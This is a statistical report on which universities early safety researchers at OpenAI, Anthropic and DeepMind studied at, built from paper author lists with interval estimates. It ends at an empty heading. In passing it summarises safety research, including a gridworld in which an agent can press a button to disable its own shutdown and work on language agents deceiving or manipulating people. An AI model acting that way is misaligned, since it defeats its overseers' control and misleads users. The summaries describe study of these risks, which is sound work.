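# Berkeley and Stanford compared with other universities as sources of safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

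## The labs, the universities and the rules for counting people

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. Each employs researchers to work on the safety of its models. This report covers where the first of those researchers studied, and in particular whether the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University, both close to San Francisco, supplied more of them than six other strong institutions: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), New York University (NYU), the University of Toronto, Mila in Montreal, Oxford and Cambridge. No one appears to have published a count of the labs' safety staff by university, so any figure has to start from the names on research papers. It also depends heavily on the rule used to tie a person to a university.

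### The labs and their safety work

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company (OpenAI, 2015). *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) is an interview with one of its early researchers, held at its San Francisco office for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Amodei recalled joining in July 2016, about a year earlier, and put the staff at about 55. The safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks. In a team of three, one hire could change a university's share by a third.

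DeepMind, the oldest of the three labs, started in London in 2010 and stayed there after Google bought it in 2014, according to *DeepMind*, a profile by Partnership on AI, an industry body that the company belongs to. Business Insider reported that Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined an AI safety group there, but could not establish when the group had formed. A wiki, *Timeline of DeepMind*, lists a paper on "safely interruptible" systems, which do not learn to resist a person trying to stop them, under June 2016, so safety work had begun by then at the latest. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. The safety team's recent recruitment notice, *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind is Hiring*, says most people will probably do best in San Francisco or London, so the team is no longer based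 only in London.

Anthropic began at the start of 2021, also in San Francisco, with safety as its stated purpose. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million of funding and promised research into making large models steerable, interpretable and robust. It had around 40 people by its second funding round, in 2022. Its principal offices were still in San Francisco when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public.

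Two kinds of work count as safety work here. One is alignment research, which aims to make a model do what people intend. When joining DeepMind, Leike described the problem as finding a good objective function (the score a system learns to raise) and giving artificial agents reasons to act in people's interests. An early example is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. People judged which of two short clips of behaviour was better, and the system learned its goal from their answers.

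Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Training produces a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and researchers look for parts of it that perform a recognisable computation. Anthropic described its early efforts as "mathematically reverse engineering the behavior of small language models".

Alignment and interpretability cover less than what many people mean by AI safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found no accepted standard for what counts as AI safety, so it wrote a deliberately broad definition that includes bias, fairness and the testing of deployed systems as well as alignment and explainability. It advises readers to treat its numbers as estimates. A count limited to alignment and interpretability leaves out people such as a lab's fairness specialists, and a wider definition could change how the universities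 rank.

### Where the universities are

Berkeley is across the bay from San Francisco, about 10 miles from the city centre, and Stanford is some 30 miles to the south-east. Oxford and Cambridge are similarly near DeepMind, each roughly 50 miles from central London. The other four universities are MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts, NYU in New York City, Toronto and Montreal. None is near a lab's main office, as all four are more than 2,000 miles from San Francisco and more than 3,000 from London.

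Mila is a research institute, and its students enrol mainly at the Université de Montréal and McGill University. So a person counts for Mila if they belonged to the institute, whichever university awarded their degree.

### Three rules for tying a person to a university

Most researchers have studied or worked at several universities, and there are at least three defensible rules for deciding which to count. Under the doctorate rule, a person counts for the university where they began a doctorate, whether or not they finished it. Under the any-degree rule, a person counts for every university where they studied at any level. Under the last-post rule, a person counts for the university where they last studied or worked before joining a lab.

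Two careers show how much turns on the choice. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took a first degree at Stanford and a doctorate at Princeton, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*, a profile by the charity that gave him a doctoral fellowship. On his own website, Amodei gives the same doctorate, followed by a postdoctoral post at Stanford's medical school. The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026) lists him as a graduate alumnus of 2011. (The foundation calls his subject physics and the website calls it biophysics, which makes no difference to the university.)

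Samuel Bowman, by contrast, left Stanford for a job elsewhere. His NYU page lists a 2016 Stanford doctorate and an associate professorship at NYU, from which he has been on leave since the summer of 2022, mainly to lead a research group at Anthropic. His personal site gives the same account and still describes him as formally on leave from NYU. An old biography, ACL Wiki's *User:Sbowman*, adds a first degree in linguistics from the University of Chicago. In Stanford's *Podcast episode* with Bowman, Chris Potts, one of his two doctoral supervisors, says that Bowman went directly from the doctorate to the NYU faculty.

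| | Doctorate rule | Any-degree rule | Last-post rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Princeton | Stanford and Princeton | Stanford |
| Samuel Bowman | Stanford | Chicago and Stanford | NYU |

If these two were the whole roster, Stanford would have one of them (Bowman) under the doctorate rule, both under the any-degree rule, and one (Amodei) under the last-post rule. The total can therefore be the same under two rules even when the people counted are different. NYU would have neither under the doctorate rule and one, Bowman, under the last-post rule.

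The any-degree rule favours universities with many undergraduates, and its shares add up to more than 100% because one person can count several times. The last-post rule comes closest to describing recruitment. It works well for Bowman, who was a working NYU professor when Anthropic hired him, but badly for Amodei. It credits Stanford with his move to OpenAI, although he had worked at Baidu and Google since leaving Stanford. OpenAI's *Team update August* introduced him as a recruit from Google Brain.

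The doctorate rule is the best main rule, partly because it records where someone learned to do research and partly because its results can be compared with published figures on new doctorates. It includes unfinished doctorates because labs hire students before they graduate. Christiano, for example, was a PhD student at Berkeley when Brockman welcomed him to OpenAI in *Team update*. People who never began a doctorate count toward the total but not toward any university. The comparison with new doctorates is imperfect, since a tally of computer science doctorates would leave out Amodei, whose doctorate was in physics, and Bowman, whose doctorate came through a linguistics department.

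### Author lists as rosters

From here on, a roster is a list of one lab's early safety staff, drawn from the author lists of selected alignment and interpretability papers that appeared by the end of 2022. It excludes interns and outside co-authors. Author lists are an imperfect source, but the labs do not publish staff lists with degrees, and readers can check the names in the papers.

Counting lab staff from author lists takes some care because co-authors may work at different labs and researchers change employers. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* has six authors, including Amodei and Christiano of OpenAI and Leike of DeepMind, so its author list adds names to two labs' rosters. OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020, days before Anthropic began. He can therefore appear on the rosters of both companies, but a total for all the labs should count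 him once.

The main people missing from author lists are engineers who did not publish. OpenAI's early hiring notices include possible examples. OpenAI announced Christiano's hiring together with that of Jie Tang, who had been an engineer at Dropbox for almost five years and before that had worked in Pieter Abbeel's robotics lab at Berkeley. It announced Amodei's hiring together with that of a programmer from high-frequency trading. Someone with a similar background might build the software for a safety experiment and never be named on the paper. If such engineers came disproportionately from Berkeley and Stanford, the author lists understate both universities' shares, but two hiring notices are too few to show whether they did.

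At a very small company, counting authors can instead include too many people. If the company has around 40 staff, a paper with 30 authors would include three-quarters of them, including people who worked mainly on computing infrastructure or policy. A roster built from such papers is closer to a list of everyone who worked at Anthropic than to a list of its alignment and interpretability researchers. This matters less for Anthropic than it would elsewhere, since safety research was its stated business, but it means that "safety staff" refers to slightly different kinds of groups at Anthropic and DeepMind.

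### Shares, missing people and small numbers

If k of the N people on a roster count for a university, its share is k/N. For example, if 6 people on a hypothetical roster of 25 earned doctorates at the same university, its share is 6/25, or 24%.

Some people leave no public trace of their education. If there are u of them, the university's true share lies between k/N, if none of them went there, and (k+u)/N, if all of them did. If 4 of the 25 are untraceable, the range is 24% to 40%. Dropping those four would give 6 of 21, or 29%, but this assumes that untraceable people resemble the rest. They probably don't, because academics keep web pages that list their degrees and engineers often don't.

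Luck is a separate problem. Had one or two hires gone differently, 6 might easily have been 4 or 8. The Wilson 95% interval puts a width on this. It contains every underlying share that would make the observed one unsurprising, meaning within 1.96 standard errors of it. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(k + z²/2) / (N + z²) ± z / (N + z²) × √( k(N − k)/N + z²/4 )

For 6 of 25, the first term is 7.92/28.84, or 27.5%, and the second is 16.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from 11.5% to 43.4%. Its midpoint is a little above the observed 24% because the formula moves estimates from small samples towards 50%.

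The more familiar textbook method, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed share, which here gives 7.3% to 40.7%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the Wald interval contains the true value far less reliably than its stated 95% confidence level implies, and that the usual textbook conditions for using it safely are unreliable. For small samples they recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval. The choice matters most for universities with nobody on a roster. For 0 of 25, the Wald interval contains only 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 13.3%.

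Both kinds of doubt can apply at once. With four people untraced, the cautious range runs from 11.5%, the lower end of the interval for 6 of 25, to 59.3%, the upper end of the interval for 10 of 25. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that hires are independent. Labs recruit friends and co-authors of their employees, so one early hire from a research group can lead to several more.

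Comparisons between universities have the same problem. Suppose one university has six people on the roster and another has two. If each of those eight had been equally likely to come from either university, a split at least that lopsided would still occur 29% of the time. A lead of four people on a roster of this size is therefore weak evidence that two universities differ.

### Two explanations for a lead

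If Berkeley and Stanford lead the counts at the San Francisco labs, the reason may simply be their size and location. Both train many computer scientists, and new graduates often take jobs near where they studied. Alternatively, the two universities may have supplied more safety researchers than their size and location predict, perhaps because a few research groups there took up safety early and sent their students to the labs.

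The first check is the representation ratio, which is a university's share of safety staff divided by its share of a comparison group, such as all new computer science doctorates. A university with 24% of the staff and 6% of the doctorates would have a ratio of 4, and a ratio of 1 is proportionate. If size alone explained their numbers, Berkeley and Stanford would have ratios near 1. Being close to the labs can raise the ratios even if the universities play no special role. The stay rate, the percentage of new PhDs entering industry who take a job in the state or region where they trained, helps estimate how large this effect is. Only a ratio well above what size and proximity could together produce would favour the rival explanation.

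DeepMind's location in London provides a second check on whether closeness drives hiring. If it does, Oxford and Cambridge should have the advantage there, and graduates of Berkeley and Stanford should be scarce. If Berkeley and Stanford offer something particular in safety, their graduates should work at DeepMind too, despite the distance.

The explanations also imply different patterns within the Bay Area. If size and location explain the hiring, recruits should have had many different supervisors, and Berkeley and Stanford should have supplied similar numbers, since both are large and within commuting distance of San Francisco. A cluster of recruits around a few supervisors, or a much larger number from one university than the other, would suggest that particular research groups were the reason.

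The effects of distance and of the universities can't be fully separated, because the labs chose their locations. OpenAI's founding announcement named Abbeel of Berkeley among its advisers (along with Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila), and its founders may have settled in San Francisco partly because researchers they wanted were already nearby. If so, some of the apparent effect of distance is an effect of the universities. DeepMind chose London in 2010, years before the first dated signs of its safety work, so its roster is a cleaner test of the two effects, though a small one.

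## Where early safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic studied

The papers chosen for OpenAI and Anthropic list 39 different people. The count below includes some record of education for only seven of them. Berkeley, Stanford, Princeton and Harvard each have one doctorate among those seven, so neither Berkeley nor Stanford is clearly ahead. The homepages and theses of the other 32 people have not been checked. The tables therefore show how large each university's share could be, but can't support a ranking.

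### The OpenAI roster

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, the first two people on the roster, were at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. The sixth author, Tom Brown, gave a Gmail address and no employer, so this paper alone isn't enough to count him as OpenAI staff.

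Geoffrey Irving was the next to join. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. In a small test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

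*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method to text. People picked the best of four passages, and 5,000 such choices were enough to make a model write in a more positive or more descriptive style. The paper adds Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Alec Radford and Brown to the early staff covered here. Brown had an OpenAI address by then.

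Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss co-wrote the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Judges preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

The remaining six people worked on interpretability: Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined single neurons in an image-recognition network. They found that some respond to curves, and traced the connections through which the network combines these neurons into detectors for circles and other shapes. None of the six co-wrote any of the other four papers.

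The roster has 17 people, 11 from alignment papers and six from the interpretability paper. Some of them probably did not work mainly on safety. Stiennon and colleagues mark seven of their nine authors as taking part in a joint project of OpenAI's Reflection team, which worked on alignment, but not Amodei or Radford. Radford was also the lead author of the paper that introduced GPT-2, one of OpenAI's general language models. Removing him would cut the roster to 16 but would not change any university's count, since his education is among those not yet checked.

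### Where four of the 17 studied

Paul Christiano has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley, where he was in the theory group, according to a profile by METR, an AI-testing organisation he used to advise. His first degree was from MIT. Geoffrey Irving has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford, according to a profile by LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. He had also worked at Google Brain, the film studio Pixar and several other companies, so OpenAI did not recruit him straight from Stanford.

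Amodei has a doctorate from Princeton and a first degree from Stanford. The any-degree rule adds the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he studied before transferring to Stanford. Olah studied mathematics at Toronto for a year and left without a degree.

The four people checked all led teams at OpenAI. Amodei ran a safety team, Irving and later Christiano ran the Reflection team, and Olah ran the interpretability team. Well-known people are the easiest to trace, and they may have studied at different places from the researchers and engineers who worked for them. Dropping the 13 unchecked people would give Berkeley and Stanford 25% each, but that figure would cover only team leaders.

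The range for each university in the table combines the Wilson interval with an allowance for everyone else who might have studied there. "Not traced" means that a person's degrees were not checked. Most of these people may well have a public page that lists them.

**OpenAI roster, 17 people**

| | Doctorate rule | Range | Any-degree rule | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 1 | 1–94% | 1 | 1–97% |
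| Stanford | 1 | 1–94% | 2 | 3–97% |
| MIT | 0 | 0–90% | 1 | 1–97% |
| NYU | 0 | 0–90% | 0 | 0–94% |
| Toronto | 0 | 0–90% | 1 | 1–97% |
| Mila | 0 | 0–90% | 0 | 0–94% |
| Oxford | 0 | 0–90% | 0 | 0–94% |
| Cambridge | 0 | 0–90% | 0 | 0–94% |
| Other | 1 | 1–94% | 1 | 1–97% |
| No doctorate | 1 | 1–94% | – | – |
| Not traced | 13 | – | 13 | – |

The any-degree column adds up to more than 17 because Christiano and Amodei each count more than once. Its upper limits also allow for Irving's first degree, which is unchecked.

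Under the doctorate rule, Berkeley, Stanford and Princeton are tied with one person each. Tracing the other 13 people would narrow the ranges a great deal, but it might still not separate Berkeley from Stanford. If graduates of the two were equally likely to join, a final split of 7 to 1 or wider would occur 7% of the time, and a split of 8 to 1 or wider about 4% of the time. To distinguish a real difference from chance at the usual 5% threshold, one university would need at least seven of the 13 while the other had none.

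OpenAI's two recruitment notices from 2016 name more people, though few of them worked on safety. Brockman introduced eight, and OpenAI introduced another ten in August, five of whom were joining temporarily. The notices link two of the 18 to Berkeley (Christiano and the engineer Jie Tang) and two to MIT (Catherine Olsson, a recent graduate, and Prafulla Dhariwal, then an undergraduate). One was a doctoral student at Edinburgh and another at Tartu, in Estonia.

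Neither notice mentions Stanford, but readers can infer little about Stanford from that. Amodei's entry covers his speech-recognition research and his time at Google Brain but not his degrees. Most of the other entries are similar, listing employers, programming medals and software. If anything, the notices suggest that OpenAI cared more about what recruits had built than where they had studied, although a welcome message is weak evidence of how a company hires.

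### The Anthropic roster

Anthropic's roster is larger, although it comes from only two papers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) looked for simple ways to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless. One was to put about 4,600 words of sample conversations before each request, which improved the behaviour of large models with little loss of ability. The paper has 22 authors, all at Anthropic.

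The other paper, also from 2021, came from an interpretability project led by Olah and explains how very small transformers (the kind of network behind modern language models) carry out some of their computations. All 22 people who wrote the first paper also wrote this one, along with Neel Nanda, Tom Conerly and Liane Lovitt, which brings the roster to 25.

Both papers seem to list much of the company as authors, whatever their jobs. According to the interpretability paper's credits, some authors ran the computing cluster, some built training software and others mainly commented on drafts.

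A stricter roster would include only people listed in the papers as core research contributors. Askell and colleagues list six: Amanda Askell, Yuntao Bai, Anna Chen, Dawn Drain, Deep Ganguli and Ben Mann. The interpretability paper lists four: Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Nanda and Olah.

Five of the 25 have some education on record: Amodei, Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Olsson. Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, earned his bachelor's degree at Stanford and his doctorate at Harvard. Clark studied English literature and creative writing at the University of East Anglia and was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI. Olsson graduated from MIT in computer science and in brain and cognitive science, according to a 2016 OpenAI notice. Because the notice doesn't show whether she later began a doctorate, she counts as not traced under the doctorate rule.

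**Anthropic roster, 25 people**

| | Doctorate rule | Range | Any-degree rule | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 0 | 0–94% | 0 | 0–94% |
| Stanford | 0 | 0–94% | 2 | 2–98% |
| MIT | 0 | 0–94% | 1 | 1–94% |
| NYU | 0 | 0–94% | 0 | 0–94% |
| Toronto | 0 | 0–94% | 1 | 1–96% |
| Mila | 0 | 0–94% | 0 | 0–94% |
| Oxford | 0 | 0–94% | 0 | 0–94% |
| Cambridge | 0 | 0–94% | 0 | 0–94% |
| Other | 2 | 2–98% | 3 | 4–99% |
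| No doctorate | 2 | 2–98% | – | – |
| Not traced | 21 | – | 20 | – |

The only two doctorates found are Amodei's from Princeton and Kaplan's from Harvard, neither of which is among the eight universities. Amodei and Kaplan are the two people counted for Stanford under the any-degree rule, because both were undergraduates there. Whether Stanford should get credit for them depends on how relevant one considers a first degree in physics to AI safety research more than ten years later.

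Only two of the ten core researchers on the stricter roster, Olah and Olsson, have any education on record, and neither has a known doctorate. Amodei and Kaplan are not on that roster. The full table therefore gives almost no information about where the people doing most of the research had trained.

The choice of papers also affects the count. Samuel Bowman, for example, arrived in 2022, after both papers were published. Adding a paper of his from that year would give Stanford its first doctorate on this roster, putting it level with Princeton and Harvard.

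### Anthropic staff who came from OpenAI

Amodei, Brown and Olah are on both rosters, and others among Anthropic's 25 had worked at OpenAI without co-writing any of the five papers. Seven of Anthropic's founders, all former OpenAI employees, are on its roster: Amodei, Brown, Clark, Kaplan, Mann, Olah and Sam McCandlish. Olsson, who worked at OpenAI for a limited period in 2016, brings the total to at least eight of 25, or 32%. The true number may be higher, because Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2020 with nine other employees.

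All five people at Anthropic with some education on record are among these eight. The Anthropic table therefore has no evidence yet about people the company recruited from places other than OpenAI. It mostly repeats OpenAI's hires from a few years earlier.

Some people appear in both tables, so adding the tables would count them twice. Stanford would have four people under the any-degree rule instead of three (Amodei, Irving and Kaplan), and Toronto would have two instead of one (Olah). The next table lists each person once.

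| | Roster | Doctorate | Other university study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Berkeley, computer science | MIT |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | Stanford, computer science | Not traced |
| Dario Amodei | Both | Princeton, physics | Caltech, Stanford |
| Chris Olah | Both | None | Toronto, one year |
| Jared Kaplan | Anthropic | Harvard, physics | Stanford |
| Jack Clark | Anthropic | None | East Anglia |
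| Catherine Olsson | Anthropic | Not traced | MIT |

Before any correction for size or distance, four universities tie for first under the doctorate rule, with one person each. Two of them, Princeton and Harvard, are not among the eight compared here. Under the any-degree rule, Stanford leads with three people, followed by MIT with two. Berkeley has one, as do Toronto, Princeton, Harvard, Caltech and East Anglia.

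Stanford's lead over Berkeley is too small to mean much. If each of the four people had been equally likely to come from either university, a split of 3 to 1 or wider would occur 62.5% of the time. The data so far also don't show a shared lead for Berkeley and Stanford, which the two earlier explanations are meant to account for. A shared lead may appear once someone traces the other 32 people.

### Physicists and people without a doctorate

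Of the four known doctorates, the two at Anthropic, Amodei's and Kaplan's, are in physics, and the other two are in computer science. This may only reflect who founded Anthropic, since physicists are likely to know and hire other physicists. Even so, if half of the staff with doctorates trained outside computer science, a large computer science department would give a university an advantage in only half of the hiring.

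At least two of the 39 people, Olah and Clark, never took a doctorate. That includes at least one of OpenAI's 17 people (6%) and at least two of Anthropic's 25 (8%). Another 33 people have not been checked for a doctorate, so the combined share without one could be anywhere from 5% to 90%, before allowing for chance. The true share is probably well above 5%, because many of the unchecked people at Anthropic worked on software and computing systems, where a doctorate is less often expected.

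Neither Clark nor Olah has a doctorate, but only Olah belongs on a roster limited to researchers. Clark joined OpenAI to work on strategy and communications, while Olah led interpretability research at two labs. Olah learned research mainly at Google Brain, where he started as an intern. Toronto gets credit for him under the any-degree rule because he studied mathematics there for only a year, but no university does under the doctorate rule, which seems right.

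If many of the unchecked people have no doctorate, every university's representation ratio will fall, because these people enlarge the roster but not the comparison group of new doctorates. If half the roster had no doctorate, a university whose share of the other half matched its share of new doctorates would have a ratio of 0.5. Calculating the ratio only among people with doctorates would avoid this.

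### OpenAI's safety authors in 2023

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a later OpenAI paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the performance gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. Adding an incentive to give confident answers raised this to nearly 80%.

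The paper has 12 authors, all at OpenAI, and only Wu was also among the original 17. At least five of those 17 had left by 2023: Amodei, Brown and Olah for Anthropic, Irving for DeepMind, and Christiano to run his own research organisation. The 2023 list is therefore an almost entirely new sample of OpenAI's safety staff, so in principle it is a useful check.

So far, only Leike's education is on record. He took his first degrees at Freiburg in Germany and his doctorate at the Australian National University, so he counts as "other" under both rules. None of the 12 people has yet been traced to any of the eight universities, but each university could have as many as 11. Allowing for chance, the range for each university's share is 0% to 99%.

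Leike was also a team leader, co-leading the superalignment project, OpenAI's effort to control models more capable than people. Burns and colleagues mark ten of the 12 as primary authors, not including Leike. The education of all ten is still unchecked. Their degrees would be the best place to start filling in the count, since these ten did most of the work and almost none of them appear on the earlier rosters.

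## Where early safety staff at DeepMind in London studied

Four alignment papers from 2017 to 2021 name 14 DeepMind staff. Six of them have a doctorate on record: two from the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, and one each from Cambridge, Stanford, Harvard and Lugano in Switzerland. Oxford and Cambridge together have one known doctorate, as do Berkeley and Stanford. The clearest pattern lies outside these four universities, since three of the six people studied under or alongside Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general intelligence who taught at ANU.

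### The DeepMind roster

DeepMind's early safety staff included Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and co-founder Shane Legg, who all worked on the 2017 backflip experiment by Christiano and colleagues.

Later that year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight safety problems into small test worlds on grids no larger than ten squares by ten. In one, an agent's route to its goal crosses a square that shuts it down half the time, but the agent can take a detour and press a button that disables the shutdown. The team scored agents on the reward the agents could see and on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Where the two differed, two standard learning agents did well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden measure. Victoria Krakovna, Pedro Ortega, Tom Everitt, Andrew Lefrancq and Laurent Orseau also co-wrote the paper.

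*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed using feedback to learn a model of what a user wants and training an agent to satisfy that model. These agents would then help the user judge harder tasks. Vishal Maini is the only new member of staff on the paper. David Krueger of Mila worked on it as an intern, so he is not counted. Including him would give Mila one person out of 15.

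By 2021 the research had moved to language models. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) argued in *Alignment of Language Agents* that a system that only produces text can still do harm, for instance by deceiving or manipulating people. The paper adds five names to the list: Zachary Kenton, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel, Vladimir Mikulik and Geoffrey Irving, who had come from OpenAI.

All four papers are about alignment, so the roster leaves out anyone at DeepMind who worked only on interpretability in those years. The papers also don't list their authors' cities, so counting them as London staff is an inference from the location of DeepMind's main office.

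### Where six of the 14 studied

Legg earned his doctorate at the University of Lugano with the thesis *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Leike submitted *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) at ANU, and Everitt's ANU thesis is *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Everitt was working at DeepMind before he finished. The 2017 paper lists both DeepMind and ANU as his employers, and the 2018 paper lists only DeepMind.

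Krakovna has a doctorate in statistics and machine learning from Harvard, according to *Victoria Krakovna*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, the AI-risk charity she co-founded. Ortega has a doctorate from Cambridge and a first degree in engineering from the University of Chile, according to *Pedro Ortega*, his old staff page at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. Irving has a doctorate from Stanford, already counted under OpenAI.

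For two of the remaining eight people, Martic and Orseau, a search for their doctorates found nothing usable. The education of the other six (Lefrancq, Maini, Kenton, Weidinger, Gabriel and Mikulik) has not yet been checked.

**DeepMind roster, 14 people**

| | Doctorate rule | Range | Any-degree rule | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 0 | 0–79% | 0 | 0–96% |
| Stanford | 1 | 1–84% | 1 | 1–96% |
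| MIT | 0 | 0–79% | 0 | 0–96% |
| NYU | 0 | 0–79% | 0 | 0–96% |
| Toronto | 0 | 0–79% | 0 | 0–96% |
| Mila | 0 | 0–79% | 0 | 0–96% |
| Oxford | 0 | 0–79% | 0 | 0–96% |
| Cambridge | 1 | 1–84% | 1 | 1–99% |
| Other | 4 | 12–96% | 5 | 16–100% |
| No doctorate | 0 | 0–79% | – | – |
| Not traced | 8 | – | 8 | – |

The ranges use the same method as those for the other two labs. They are wider under the any-degree rule because the first degrees of Legg, Krakovna, Everitt and Irving are also unchecked.

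All six traced people have doctorates, whereas Chris Olah and Jack Clark, at the San Francisco labs, have none. DeepMind may have preferred people with doctorates more strongly than those labs did. In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike said the safety team would love to hire more people with a machine learning PhD "or equivalent experience". But several of the six were easy to trace because they had written doctoral theses, and people without doctorates would have been harder to trace.

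### Marcus Hutter's students

Hutter supervised Legg's doctorate while working at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA), near Lugano, and supervised Leike's after moving to ANU. Everitt studied alongside Leike at ANU and published with Hutter.

Their field was universal artificial intelligence, the mathematics of an ideal agent that could learn to do well in almost any setting. In his thesis, Legg traces it to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described an ideal way to predict a sequence. The method uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. In the late 1990s Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, weighs possible environments in the same way and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, since it would need infinite computing power, but researchers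 can prove theorems about it.

Legg used the theory to define machine intelligence as the reward an agent would earn across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. He ended the thesis by asking whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind.

Leike found a serious weakness in that definition. AIXI starts with a prior, a set of initial weights on the possible environments, and Leike proved that a bad prior can make it misbehave drastically. Legg's measure also depends on the choice of prior, which led Leike to call it "entirely subjective". This work was close to alignment research. The gridworlds also model an agent that acts, observes and collects reward, and they test what happens when the reward leaves out something the designers care about.

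The links among these people go back well before the first safety papers. Legg thanked Orseau in his thesis, and Leike did the same eight years later. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Auer, Hutter and Orseau, records that Orseau, then at AgroParisTech in France, helped to run a research seminar with Hutter in 2013. Counting Orseau, whose doctorate is untraced, four of the nine people on the 2017 and 2018 papers had a connection to Hutter. Leike also thanked DeepMind for travel money, so he had some contact with the company before he finished at ANU. Hutter moved to DeepMind in London in 2019, according to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, but he co-wrote none of the four papers and is not on the roster.

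Few other academic groups could have supplied people like this. Leike wrote that serious researchers had avoided discussing human-level AI for decades, and Legg remarked that many funding agencies would not pay for such speculative work. DeepMind set out to build general AI, and Legg, one of its founders, had been Hutter's student, so the company had good reason to look to Hutter's other students. None of these sources shows who recruited whom, so Legg's role is a guess.

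In a second profile by the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna recalls getting involved in the rationality community, a loose movement interested in clear reasoning and long-term risks, while in graduate school. This convinced her that AI safety mattered, and she met AI researchers by organising the institute's events. She counts towards Harvard under the doctorate rule, but by her account her interest in safety came largely from outside her department.

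ANU's two people are 14% of the roster, with a range of 4% to 88%. That range is calculated as if each hire were independent, which is unlikely for people who shared a supervisor or a student office. Hutter's students are better evidence that one research group can supply a lab with staff than of ANU's underlying share. They also show that the group can be far from the lab, since Canberra is more than 10,000 miles from London.

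### Oxford and Cambridge against Berkeley and Stanford

Of the 14 people, only Ortega is known to have a doctorate from Oxford or Cambridge, and only Irving is known to have one from Berkeley or Stanford. Each pair of universities therefore accounts for 7% of the group, with a range of 1% to 84%. Counting any degree, rather than only doctorates, gives the same tie.

Irving came to DeepMind from OpenAI, so he is weak evidence that DeepMind recruited from Stanford. The 2017 and 2018 papers, which came out before he joined, give a slightly cleaner comparison. They name nine people. Of the five whose education has been traced, one studied at Oxford or Cambridge and none at Berkeley or Stanford. The range is 2% to 81% for Oxford and Cambridge, and 0% to 73% for Berkeley and Stanford. Tracing the other four people could easily erase the one-person difference.

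The last-post rule could change who is counted without changing the total. Ortega had left Cambridge for postdoctoral work in Germany, so Cambridge would probably lose him. Oxford might gain Leike. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which he wrote with Aslanides and Hutter, lists his affiliation as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks, but gives a Google email address for him. He held a research associate's title at the institute while employed at DeepMind. Whether Oxford deserves credit depends on whether he had the post before DeepMind hired him, and on how much of his work he did at Oxford.

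Even a complete roster would probably not show a clear difference between the pairs. To pass the 5% test already applied to OpenAI, one pair would need to gain at least seven of the eight untraced people and the other none. Most plausible outcomes, such as a final count of four to two, would be inconclusive.

Pooling the three labs helps a little. Counting Irving once, since he is on both the OpenAI and DeepMind rosters, they have 52 people, nine with a known doctorate. ANU and Harvard awarded two each, and Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge, Princeton and Lugano awarded one each. ANU and Harvard are both outside the eight, but their lead means little because 43 people still have no known doctorate.

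### Google DeepMind's safety authors in 2025

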